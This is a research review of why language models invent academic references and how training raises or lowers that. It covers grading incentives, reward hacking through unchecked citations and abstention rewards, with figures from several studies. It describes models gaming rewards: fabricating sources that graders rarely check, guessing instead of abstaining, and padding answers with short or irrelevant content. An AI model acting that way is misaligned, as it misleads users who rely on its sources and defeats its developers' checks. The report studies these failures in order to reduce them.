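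Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came well after ChatGPT's release because AI search and research assistants later began to supply citations automatically. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase in 2025 to AI agents that can write whole sections of a paper. Neither group tested its explanation. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references and found that search tools built for academic work almost never invent them. If automated tools did cause the rise, general chatbots and agents are more likely to be responsible than these specialised products.

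The audits show that better models and wider access to search had not stopped the rise by February 2026, when the *Lancet* data end. They cannot show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 has affected published papers, because both models came out later. Peer review also delays publication, so many articles from early 2026 probably contain references that authors collected with models from 2025 or earlier.

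## How post-training can raise fabrication

Post-training can raise or lower how often a model invents references. Developers use it to make models more truthful, but it also trains them to give a full answer to whatever a user asks. Three explanations for invented references lead to different predictions about the effect of post-training.

The simplest explanation for fabricated citations is that the model lacks the knowledge and fills the gap with a likely-looking reference. If this were the only cause, the fabrication rate would depend on how obscure the subject is, and post-training would change it little, because a model learns most of what it knows about the literature during pretraining.

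Another explanation is that training rewards answers that look sourced. A rater who doesn't look up a reference can't tell a fake one from a real one, so both raise the rating equally. A model trained on such ratings should cite more often even when nobody asks for sources, and the increase should appear during the training stages that use ratings.

A model may also fabricate sources because the prompt asks for them. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, so if a prompt asks for two references, it gives two, whether or not it knows any. If this is a cause, the fabrication rate should jump when a prompt calls for citations, and the jump should appear as soon as the model learns to follow instructions, even if no rater rewarded a citation.

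These explanations are compatible. Missing knowledge explains why the reference is false, while rewards and obedience explain why the model gives it instead of abstaining.

### Why guessing can pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that rewards and missing knowledge both contribute to hallucination. Their argument starts with base models and builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose first example of hallucination is references to articles that do not exist.

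Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take it. A statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of false output ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small. V/E is also small for references, because a paper has one correct author list and a huge number of plausible wrong ones. A base model that would misjudge 10% of the items should therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time, even if its training text contained no errors.

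Facts that follow no pattern are especially hard. The share of these that a base model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. An author list is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, while a journal's name partly follows from the topic. This fits Topaz and colleagues' finding that models usually get a real paper's journal right but often get its authors wrong. The argument does not explain mistakes about famous papers, which appear in thousands of bibliographies.

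A post-trained model could avoid these errors by abstaining, so OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

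*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model with probability p of being right then expects

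p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. An error costs 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 points at t = 0.75. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the latter, but its own formula gives 3.)

For the *Nature* version, the researchers put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated how they would score errors. At error penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered accuracy on the ordinary test but raised every model's score when the question stated a penalty.

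The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours. It does not show that accuracy scoring caused the models to guess, because the researchers changed the prompts and scores but not the training. None of the ten benchmarks mainly tests references, so the argument applies to citations only if a habit of guessing carries over from exam questions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment.

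### When graders check only some references

The scoring rule assumes that the grader catches every error, but a fake reference can earn full credit until someone looks it up. The calculation below extends the rule to that case and is this report's own, not Kalai and colleagues'.

Suppose a real reference earns 1 point, and so does a fake that nobody checks. A fake that a grader catches costs L points, abstaining earns 0, and graders check a random share c of all references. If a reference has a probability p of being real, the expected score for giving it is

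p + (1 − p) × [(1 − c) − cL] = 1 − k(1 − p), where k = c(1 + L).

Citing therefore increases the expected reward when p is greater than (k − 1)/k. If k is 1 or less, it does so however small the chance that the reference is real. The table gives the threshold for p.

| Share of references checked | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Half | Always pays | 50% | 80% |
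| A quarter | Always pays | Always pays | 60% |
| A tenth | Always pays | Always pays | Always pays |

The top row matches Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. In the lower rows, graders check fewer references, so the penalty must be larger to have the same effect. If graders check a fraction c of references, keeping the threshold at 75% requires a penalty of 4/c − 1, which is 39 points if they check one in ten and 399 if they check one in a hundred. If they check none, no penalty has any effect.

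These odds shape the model's behavior even if it never calculates them, because training strengthens whatever scored well. The calculation assumes that checks are random and accurate. A grader who checks only whether a source exists will never catch a real source that doesn't support the claim, so c is zero for that kind of error, however many references the grader checks.

### An experiment across training stages

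Naboulsi tested whether fabrication is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

The test has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. In each field, 100 concern well-known works, 100 concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 have no correct source. For the unanswerable questions, Naboulsi rejected any invented work whose title was close to a real title in the indexes.

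The main analysis covers twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, from three open model families. Two are Llama 3.1 models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) that other developers post-trained with a recipe called Tülu 3, and the third is OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each family has a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version further trained on preferences between answers, and a final release. Naboulsi later added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, making fifteen in total.

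Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt asked for at least two academic citations.
- The abstention prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.
- The length prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its references was fake, and as not fabricated if it had no references. The rates below are therefore shares of answers, not of references.

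On questions about obscure real works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. When all fifteen checkpoints were included, it rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Rates for the other two kinds of question also rose steeply. Most of the increase came with fine-tuning on example answers, which multiplied the odds of a fabricated answer by about 10. After preference training, the odds were about 17 times those of the base models, and the final stage did not raise them further.

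The citation cue had a large effect as well.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base models, with the later addition | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained checkpoints, with the later additions | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

When prompts asked for sources, the change in fabrication rate differed between post-trained and base models by 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints and 41.5 on fifteen. The difference was large in all three fields. Because the prompt changed while the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that asking for sources makes these post-trained models fabricate more often.

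Longer answers have more room for references, but length explains only part of the effect. The post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers when asked for long answers and 73.8% when asked for citations, a gap of 28.4 points before rounding. The gap was 28.1 points on fifteen checkpoints. In an earlier pilot with one commercial model, a Claude Haiku, asking for long answers raised fabrication more than asking for citations did, so the result may not hold for commercial assistants.

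### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure real works. A model is unlikely to remember these works, so the questions are about as hard as unanswerable ones, but a real source exists and an invented one looks plausible. If rewards had taught models to fabricate selectively, fabrication should have risen most on these questions.

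Fabrication did not rise significantly more for obscure works than for well-known ones. Across twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication rose 9% more per stage for obscure works, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.36 after correction for multiple tests). Across fifteen, they rose about 7% less, also within the range of chance. The first analysis had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size and the second 83%, or 54% and 69% at the stricter threshold that the correction could require. The second result is therefore reasonable but not decisive evidence against selective fabrication.

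The null result is weaker evidence against a broader effect of rewards. If graders check few references, training would reward citations, and so encourage them, on every question. Models should still fabricate less about works they can recall, but the scoring partly obscures this because it counts an answer as fabricated if it names the right paper and adds one invented reference.

### Citing more or inventing more

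Base models may seem more honest only because they rarely cite anything. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation and, in brackets, the average number of citations per answer.

| Family | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% (0.26) | 61.5% (0.89) | 79.8% (1.37) | 80.3% (1.41) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% (0.24) | 66.6% (0.91) | 84.1% (1.39) | 84.2% (1.39) |
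| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% (0.09) | 54.9% (0.76) | 76.1% (1.33) | 76.3% (1.31) |

On average, base models cited something in about 15% of answers and post-trained models in about 74%. This difference would greatly increase fabrication even if every model were equally likely to invent a source when it cited one.

Of the study's 25,530 answers with a citation, about 14,380 contained a fake one. Base models wrote only about 1,630 of these answers, and their rates under the neutral and citation prompts imply that at least 490 of those contained a fake. The share with a fake was therefore between 53% and 58% for post-trained models and between 30% and 100% for base models. Because these ranges overlap, the totals cannot show whether post-training made a model more likely to invent a source once it cited one.

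Naboulsi also adjusted for the number of citations. On fifteen checkpoints, this cut the main odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28. That ratio measures how much more the citation cue raised the odds of fabrication in post-trained models. Some effect remains, but the adjustment cannot cleanly separate citing more from inventing more, because the prompt itself changes the number of citations.

The obedience explanation fits much of this evidence. Fabrication rose most when the models learned from example answers, before preference training, and a direct request for sources raised it further. The models included citations in 31.9% of all answers under the abstention prompt, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt. Fabrication was also much higher after post-training under the neutral prompt, but obedience might explain this too, because many of the questions themselves ask for a source.

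Unlike the other base models, Qwen's behaved much like a post-trained model, fabricating in 47.8% of answers under the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain this. The model may have learned to follow instructions from its pretraining text, but the study did not test that.

Rewards could still have played a part. People or models may have chosen the example answers because they looked well supported. Preference training then raised the number of citations per answer by 53% to 75% in the three families. A preference for answers with more citations could explain this increase, but so could a preference for longer answers.

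### Whether judges reward the number of citations

Naboulsi also built a simple automatic judge to see whether it would favour the models that fabricate more. The judge compared answers by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, without checking whether the sources existed. In 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time.

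The judge preferred the post-trained model almost entirely because its answers had more citations. When both answers had the same number of citations, the judge chose the post-trained model 51.5% of the time, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. More convincing author names and journals made almost no difference.

This is weak evidence about real training. Naboulsi trained the judge on Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained models. If the training labels marked which answers those were, the judge learned to recognise them, and the result mainly confirms that post-trained models in both families cite more. The judge is also a program, so its choices cannot show whether human raters prefer answers with more citations. The test does show that rewarding the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more.

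### How reliable the measurements are

Index lookups alone agreed with hand labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Naboulsi therefore had a language model with web search recheck the citations that the indexes did not confirm. In a later sample of 150 citations, weighted to represent the whole set, the combined method was right 71.9% of the time. It found about 78% of the fabricated citations, and the language model was right about 48 of the 60 citations it called fabricated. Naboulsi did all the hand labeling alone, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed.

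The language model's verdicts also drifted during the study. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49.1% of the next 7,500, and the rate never came back down, although the mix of questions and models hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that the drift affected some training stages more than others (p = 0.83). The drift also did not clearly differ by prompt (p = 0.12), though a related test found a difference for the prompt that allowed abstention.

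The indexes also confirmed some fake citations. In the hand-labelled sample, eight of the 20 they confirmed were fake, so Naboulsi rechecked 6,852 others. Without this correction, the difference is 33.5 points instead of 47.8. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but errors of this size probably cannot explain the whole effect of the citation cue.

The legal results are less certain than the others. The language model could not search CourtListener, so it may have accepted citations that paired a real case name with the wrong volume and page. It also never classified any citation as unsupported, so the study does not show how post-training affects unsupported citations.

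A linear probe on Tülu 3 8B's internal activations separated fake from real citations on new questions with an AUC of 0.886. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. These results agree with Chen and colleagues' probe results and have the same limits.

The study is a preprint. Naboulsi planned to test 23 checkpoints, ran twelve, and added three after seeing the first results, under a rule fixed before collecting their answers. The models have 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the main experiment includes no commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the largest assistants.

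### Newer models that cite more

*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 14,056 research-level mathematics problems and includes tests of larger models. The researchers gave 90 of the problems to each of eight open models, without internet access. The models formed four pairs, each with an older and a newer release. A language model extracted anything that looked like a reference from their reasoning, and a search agent then looked for each source online.

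| Older and newer model | References per response | Fake references per response | Share that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

In all four pairs, the newer model gave more fake references per response, but the share of references that were fake rose in only two. Across the four pairs combined, about 19% of the older models' references were fake, compared with about 17% of the newer models'. The newer models gave five times as many fake references because they gave nearly six times as many references overall.

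Son and colleagues suggest that the cause may be reinforcement learning with search tools. Developers now often train models to find sources and reward them for basing claims on what they find. If such a model later runs without a search tool, it may keep citing sources and invent the ones it would otherwise have looked up. The researchers did not test this, and the newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and other parts of their post-training. A direct test would compare one model before and after search training, with the tools switched off both times.

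The counts may also overstate how many fabricated references a reader would see, because they cover the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, and longer reasoning has more room for references. Some of the "fake" sources may be real papers that the search agent could not find, especially in specialised mathematics.

Whether a model attempts a problem also affects how often it fabricates citations. Son and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking 500 of the problems with and without an instruction to attempt a solution and identify any unresolved steps. Without the instruction, 22% of responses did not attempt the problem, and many of those only listed related papers and declared the problem open. With the instruction, every response attempted the problem, and the share with fabricated citations, as judged by Claude Opus 5, fell from 38% to 7%. The model was the same in both conditions,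 so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the difference.

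## How training can lower fabrication

A model will fabricate fewer references if it has memorized more real ones, declines to answer when its confidence is low, or checks each reference before giving it. But memorizing more usually takes a larger model, declining loses some correct answers, and checking takes extra computation on every request.

### Knowing more references

Larger models recall more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, found that accuracy on its factual benchmark correlates closely with model size.

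A model with more knowledge can avoid many fabrications without declining to answer. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated a reference in 13.0% of responses. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the prompts, but its fabrication rate was less than three percentage points lower. Sonnet 4.5 also named real papers at least twice as often as Opus 4.8.

Adding knowledge after pretraining is harder. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions. On four tests without lookup, the model's average share of correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and its average share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. *TruthRL* suggests that training on answers the model had not learned in pretraining taught it to answer questions even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. This may also have happened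 in Naboulsi's experiment, where fabrication rose most when models learned from example answers. If an example cites a paper the model has never learned, the model may learn to cite without learning the paper.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argued that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing, but they did not retrain a model to test this. Wei and colleagues tested it by training the same model on the same questions with two different rewards. Both rewards gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For "I don't know", one gave −1 and the other, called TruthRL, gave 0.

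Training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. An automatic verifier marks each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, and assigns the reward.
3. The software compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

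Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. TruthRL gives them rewards of −1 and 0, which become advantages of −1 and +1. If abstaining also scored −1, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from the pair. When a group contains a correct answer and an abstention, the abstention has the lower reward, so training discourages it. The model should therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it usually gets wrong. Under TruthRL, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

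The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B without lookup, averaged over four sets of questions. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reward of −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

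When training treated an abstention as a wrong answer, models stopped abstaining and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Treating an abstention as neutral cut wrong answers to about a third of that level, but also reduced correct answers by about six per 100 questions. This is direct evidence that rewarding accuracy alone makes a model guess, at least for small models and short factual questions.

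Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern but lost more correct answers. TruthRL reduced the model's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% and its correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

A larger reward for abstaining eliminated more correct answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to half a point in a test where Llama could use retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, while correct answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%.

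Abstention can also spread to tasks a model does well. R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model on examples that answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. Llama solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, before this training and abstained on 91.3% of them afterward. The version trained with TruthRL solved 84.6%.

### Checking whole answers against documents

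TruthRL needs a known answer to every training question. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages instead, which let them train on open-ended requests. They collected requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models, kept those that called for facts, and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each.

During training, Qwen3-8B wrote several responses to each request. A search program found the eight saved passages that best matched each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looked for contradictions between the passages and the response. The response earned a reward of 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Training otherwise worked much as in TruthRL.

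Answering "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the model from constantly abstaining. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model earned its reward by writing short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the model mostly dropped false claims. The table shows its results on short biographies and on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

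| Qwen3-8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per biography | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| PopQA, wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| PopQA, abstained | about 8% | 55.2% |
| PopQA, correct | about 20% | about 18% |

When the PopQA prompt required a best guess, the model got 20.2% right before training and 20.6% after. Training had therefore preserved the model's knowledge while making it more selective about using it.

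The average score on ten benchmarks of general skills barely changed, rising from 61.6 to 62.2. This is partly because the researchers stopped training if any of the benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

The same study tested a reward that does not check facts. A language model rated each response for overall quality from 0 to 10, and training on those ratings raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. This supports the idea that rewarding convincing answers increases false output, but the effect was small, and wrong answers to short questions fell slightly.

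Earlier attempts to train for factual accuracy often used pairs of answers, with the more accurate one marked as preferred. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried this, the rate of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%, while their own method lowered it to 37.5%. They attribute the smaller gain to collecting the pairs only once, from the original model, so the training data did not reflect later changes in the model.

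### Applying these methods to references

Neither group tested whether its method reduces fabricated references, and the contradiction check would probably miss most of them. Web pages rarely include a statement that a particular paper does not exist, so an invented reference would usually not contradict any page and would receive the full reward. A reward for references would have to depend on finding each one in an index.

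A checker such as Kim and colleagues' bibtex-updater could supply that reward. But checkers also reject some real works, so the reward would probably teach a model to avoid obscure papers, even when they are the right ones to cite.

Rewarding a model only for citing papers that exist could also lead it to replace fabricated citations with real ones that don't support its claims, since a famous paper passes an index lookup whether or not it is relevant. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded a model for the share of its claims that no document contradicted. The model learned to add true statements that were less relevant to the request. To prevent irrelevant citations, the verifier would have to check the text of the cited paper.

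### Reasoning longer before answering

A model can also spend more computation on a reference before giving it. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) measured the effect. OpenAI lets users choose GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, which affects how much it works through a request before answering.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021. For each paper, they asked for 20 relevant references, once at low effort and once at high effort. The model could not look anything up. Software then searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. A reference counted as verified if a record met three conditions:

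- The titles had a similarity of at least 0.90.
- The author lists had a similarity of at least 0.50.
- The first authors' surnames matched exactly.

A looser match counted as possible, and anything else as unresolved.

| Result | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.35% | 8.45% |
| Unresolved | 12.40% | 6.76% |
| Details agreed with the closest record | 61.5% | 71.7% |

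The verified share rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points per paper (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3). It rose in every research field shown, by 1.8 to 12.0 points. The unresolved share, which may include real works that the search missed, fell by almost half.

Both conditions in this experiment used the same GPT-5.5 weights and the same prompt, so the difference between them comes from computation at answer time, not training. A comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, however, combines the effects of training, model size and any difference in reasoning. Training still matters indirectly, because developers train models to use longer reasoning.

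The result also helps explain why GPT-5 invented more references after Xu and colleagues switched on search and reasoning together. Reasoning alone probably did not cause the increase, although the model and prompt were different.

It is less clear how reasoning helped. At high effort, the published summaries of the model's reasoning contained more expressions of caution and mentions of checking. But within either effort level, papers whose summaries had more of these did not consistently have more verified references. Harder papers may produce both more caution and more errors, which would hide any benefit. Mobini and colleagues also note that the model may have switched to citing more famous or better-indexed papers.

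The lookups may have run differently at low and high effort. OpenAlex, which the software searched first, supplied 8,748 matches at low effort but only 5,779 at high effort, while Crossref's matches rose from 5,582 to 9,898. If OpenAlex failed more often during the high-effort checks, that would more likely have made the software miss some real references than inflated the gain.

GPT-5.5 gave all 20 references in 1,999 of the 2,000 responses, and six in the other. The improvement with more reasoning therefore came almost entirely from giving better references rather than leaving out doubtful ones.

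### Accuracy and guessing in current models

Published hallucination rates often combine what a model knows with how willing it is to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed to measure both. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The questions test factual knowledge, so the scores do not measure how often a model invents references.

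The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines its hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + unanswered questions).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the other ten has a rate of 100%.

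The benchmark also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Readers can calculate the rest of the table from the published scores, apart from rounding.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
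| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial or unanswered | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 abstained less often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Out of 100 questions, it gave about nine more correct answers and about 17 more wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three for net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

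A developer can reduce guessing without losing much accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% when it came out in November 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis put their accuracy at 56% and 55%, respectively. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% of all questions to about 22%. These figures cannot show whether a truth-based reward or some other change was responsible.

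A model that guesses less on factual questions does not always invent fewer references. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates on the original benchmark (25%) but the highest failure rate in Naser's audit at the stricter threshold.

### What developers report

Developers can report a model's accuracy without showing how often it guesses. On a Google benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly from memory, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Artificial Analysis also found that Gemini 3 Pro was highly accurate, but measured a hallucination rate of 88%, which means the model usually guessed when it did not know the answer.

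With web search, the three models scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2% on Google's benchmark, and the gap between Gemini and Claude shrank from 46 points to 11. The tests with and without search may have used different questions, so the gain for any one model is uncertain.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5-mini often abstains on short factual questions. Outside evidence that it does the same with references is weak, because Naser's audit does not establish why the model recalled so few papers.

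At least one public ranking now gives credit for abstaining. According to Raschka (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations on it counts for 5%. At Gemini 4 Carbon's scores, an extra guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. This removes some of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised, though only in this ranking.

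### The case against abstaining

Whether a user should prefer a model that abstains depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and anything else scores 0. On 100 questions from the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 − 5L. Fable is the better choice if L is below about 0.53, and Carbon is better if L is above that.

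A researcher who looks up every reference loses only a little time on a false one, so L is small and a model that offers more leads is more useful. Even a slightly garbled title can help, because it may lead to the real paper, whereas a refusal gives the researcher nothing to search for. For a lawyer who files a brief without checking it, one invented case can do far more harm than a correct citation does good.

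People may also prefer a model that always gives an answer, which would give developers a commercial reason to limit refusals. The training experiments provide little evidence about this. After Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its answers to general requests were shorter, but a language model acting as judge preferred them to a comparison model's answers 59.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% before training. That suggests a model can leave out doubtful claims without making its answers less appealing, but the judge was not a person, and the result does not show how people react when a model refuses to answer.

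A model asked for references can often give a shorter list instead of refusing entirely. At high effort, GPT-5.5 gave an average of 1.4 unresolved references per list of 20. If it could identify them, it could leave them out and still provide more than 18 references on average. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that training can teach a model to recognise when its answer to a single question is likely to be wrong, but they did not test whether it can do so for each entry in a list.
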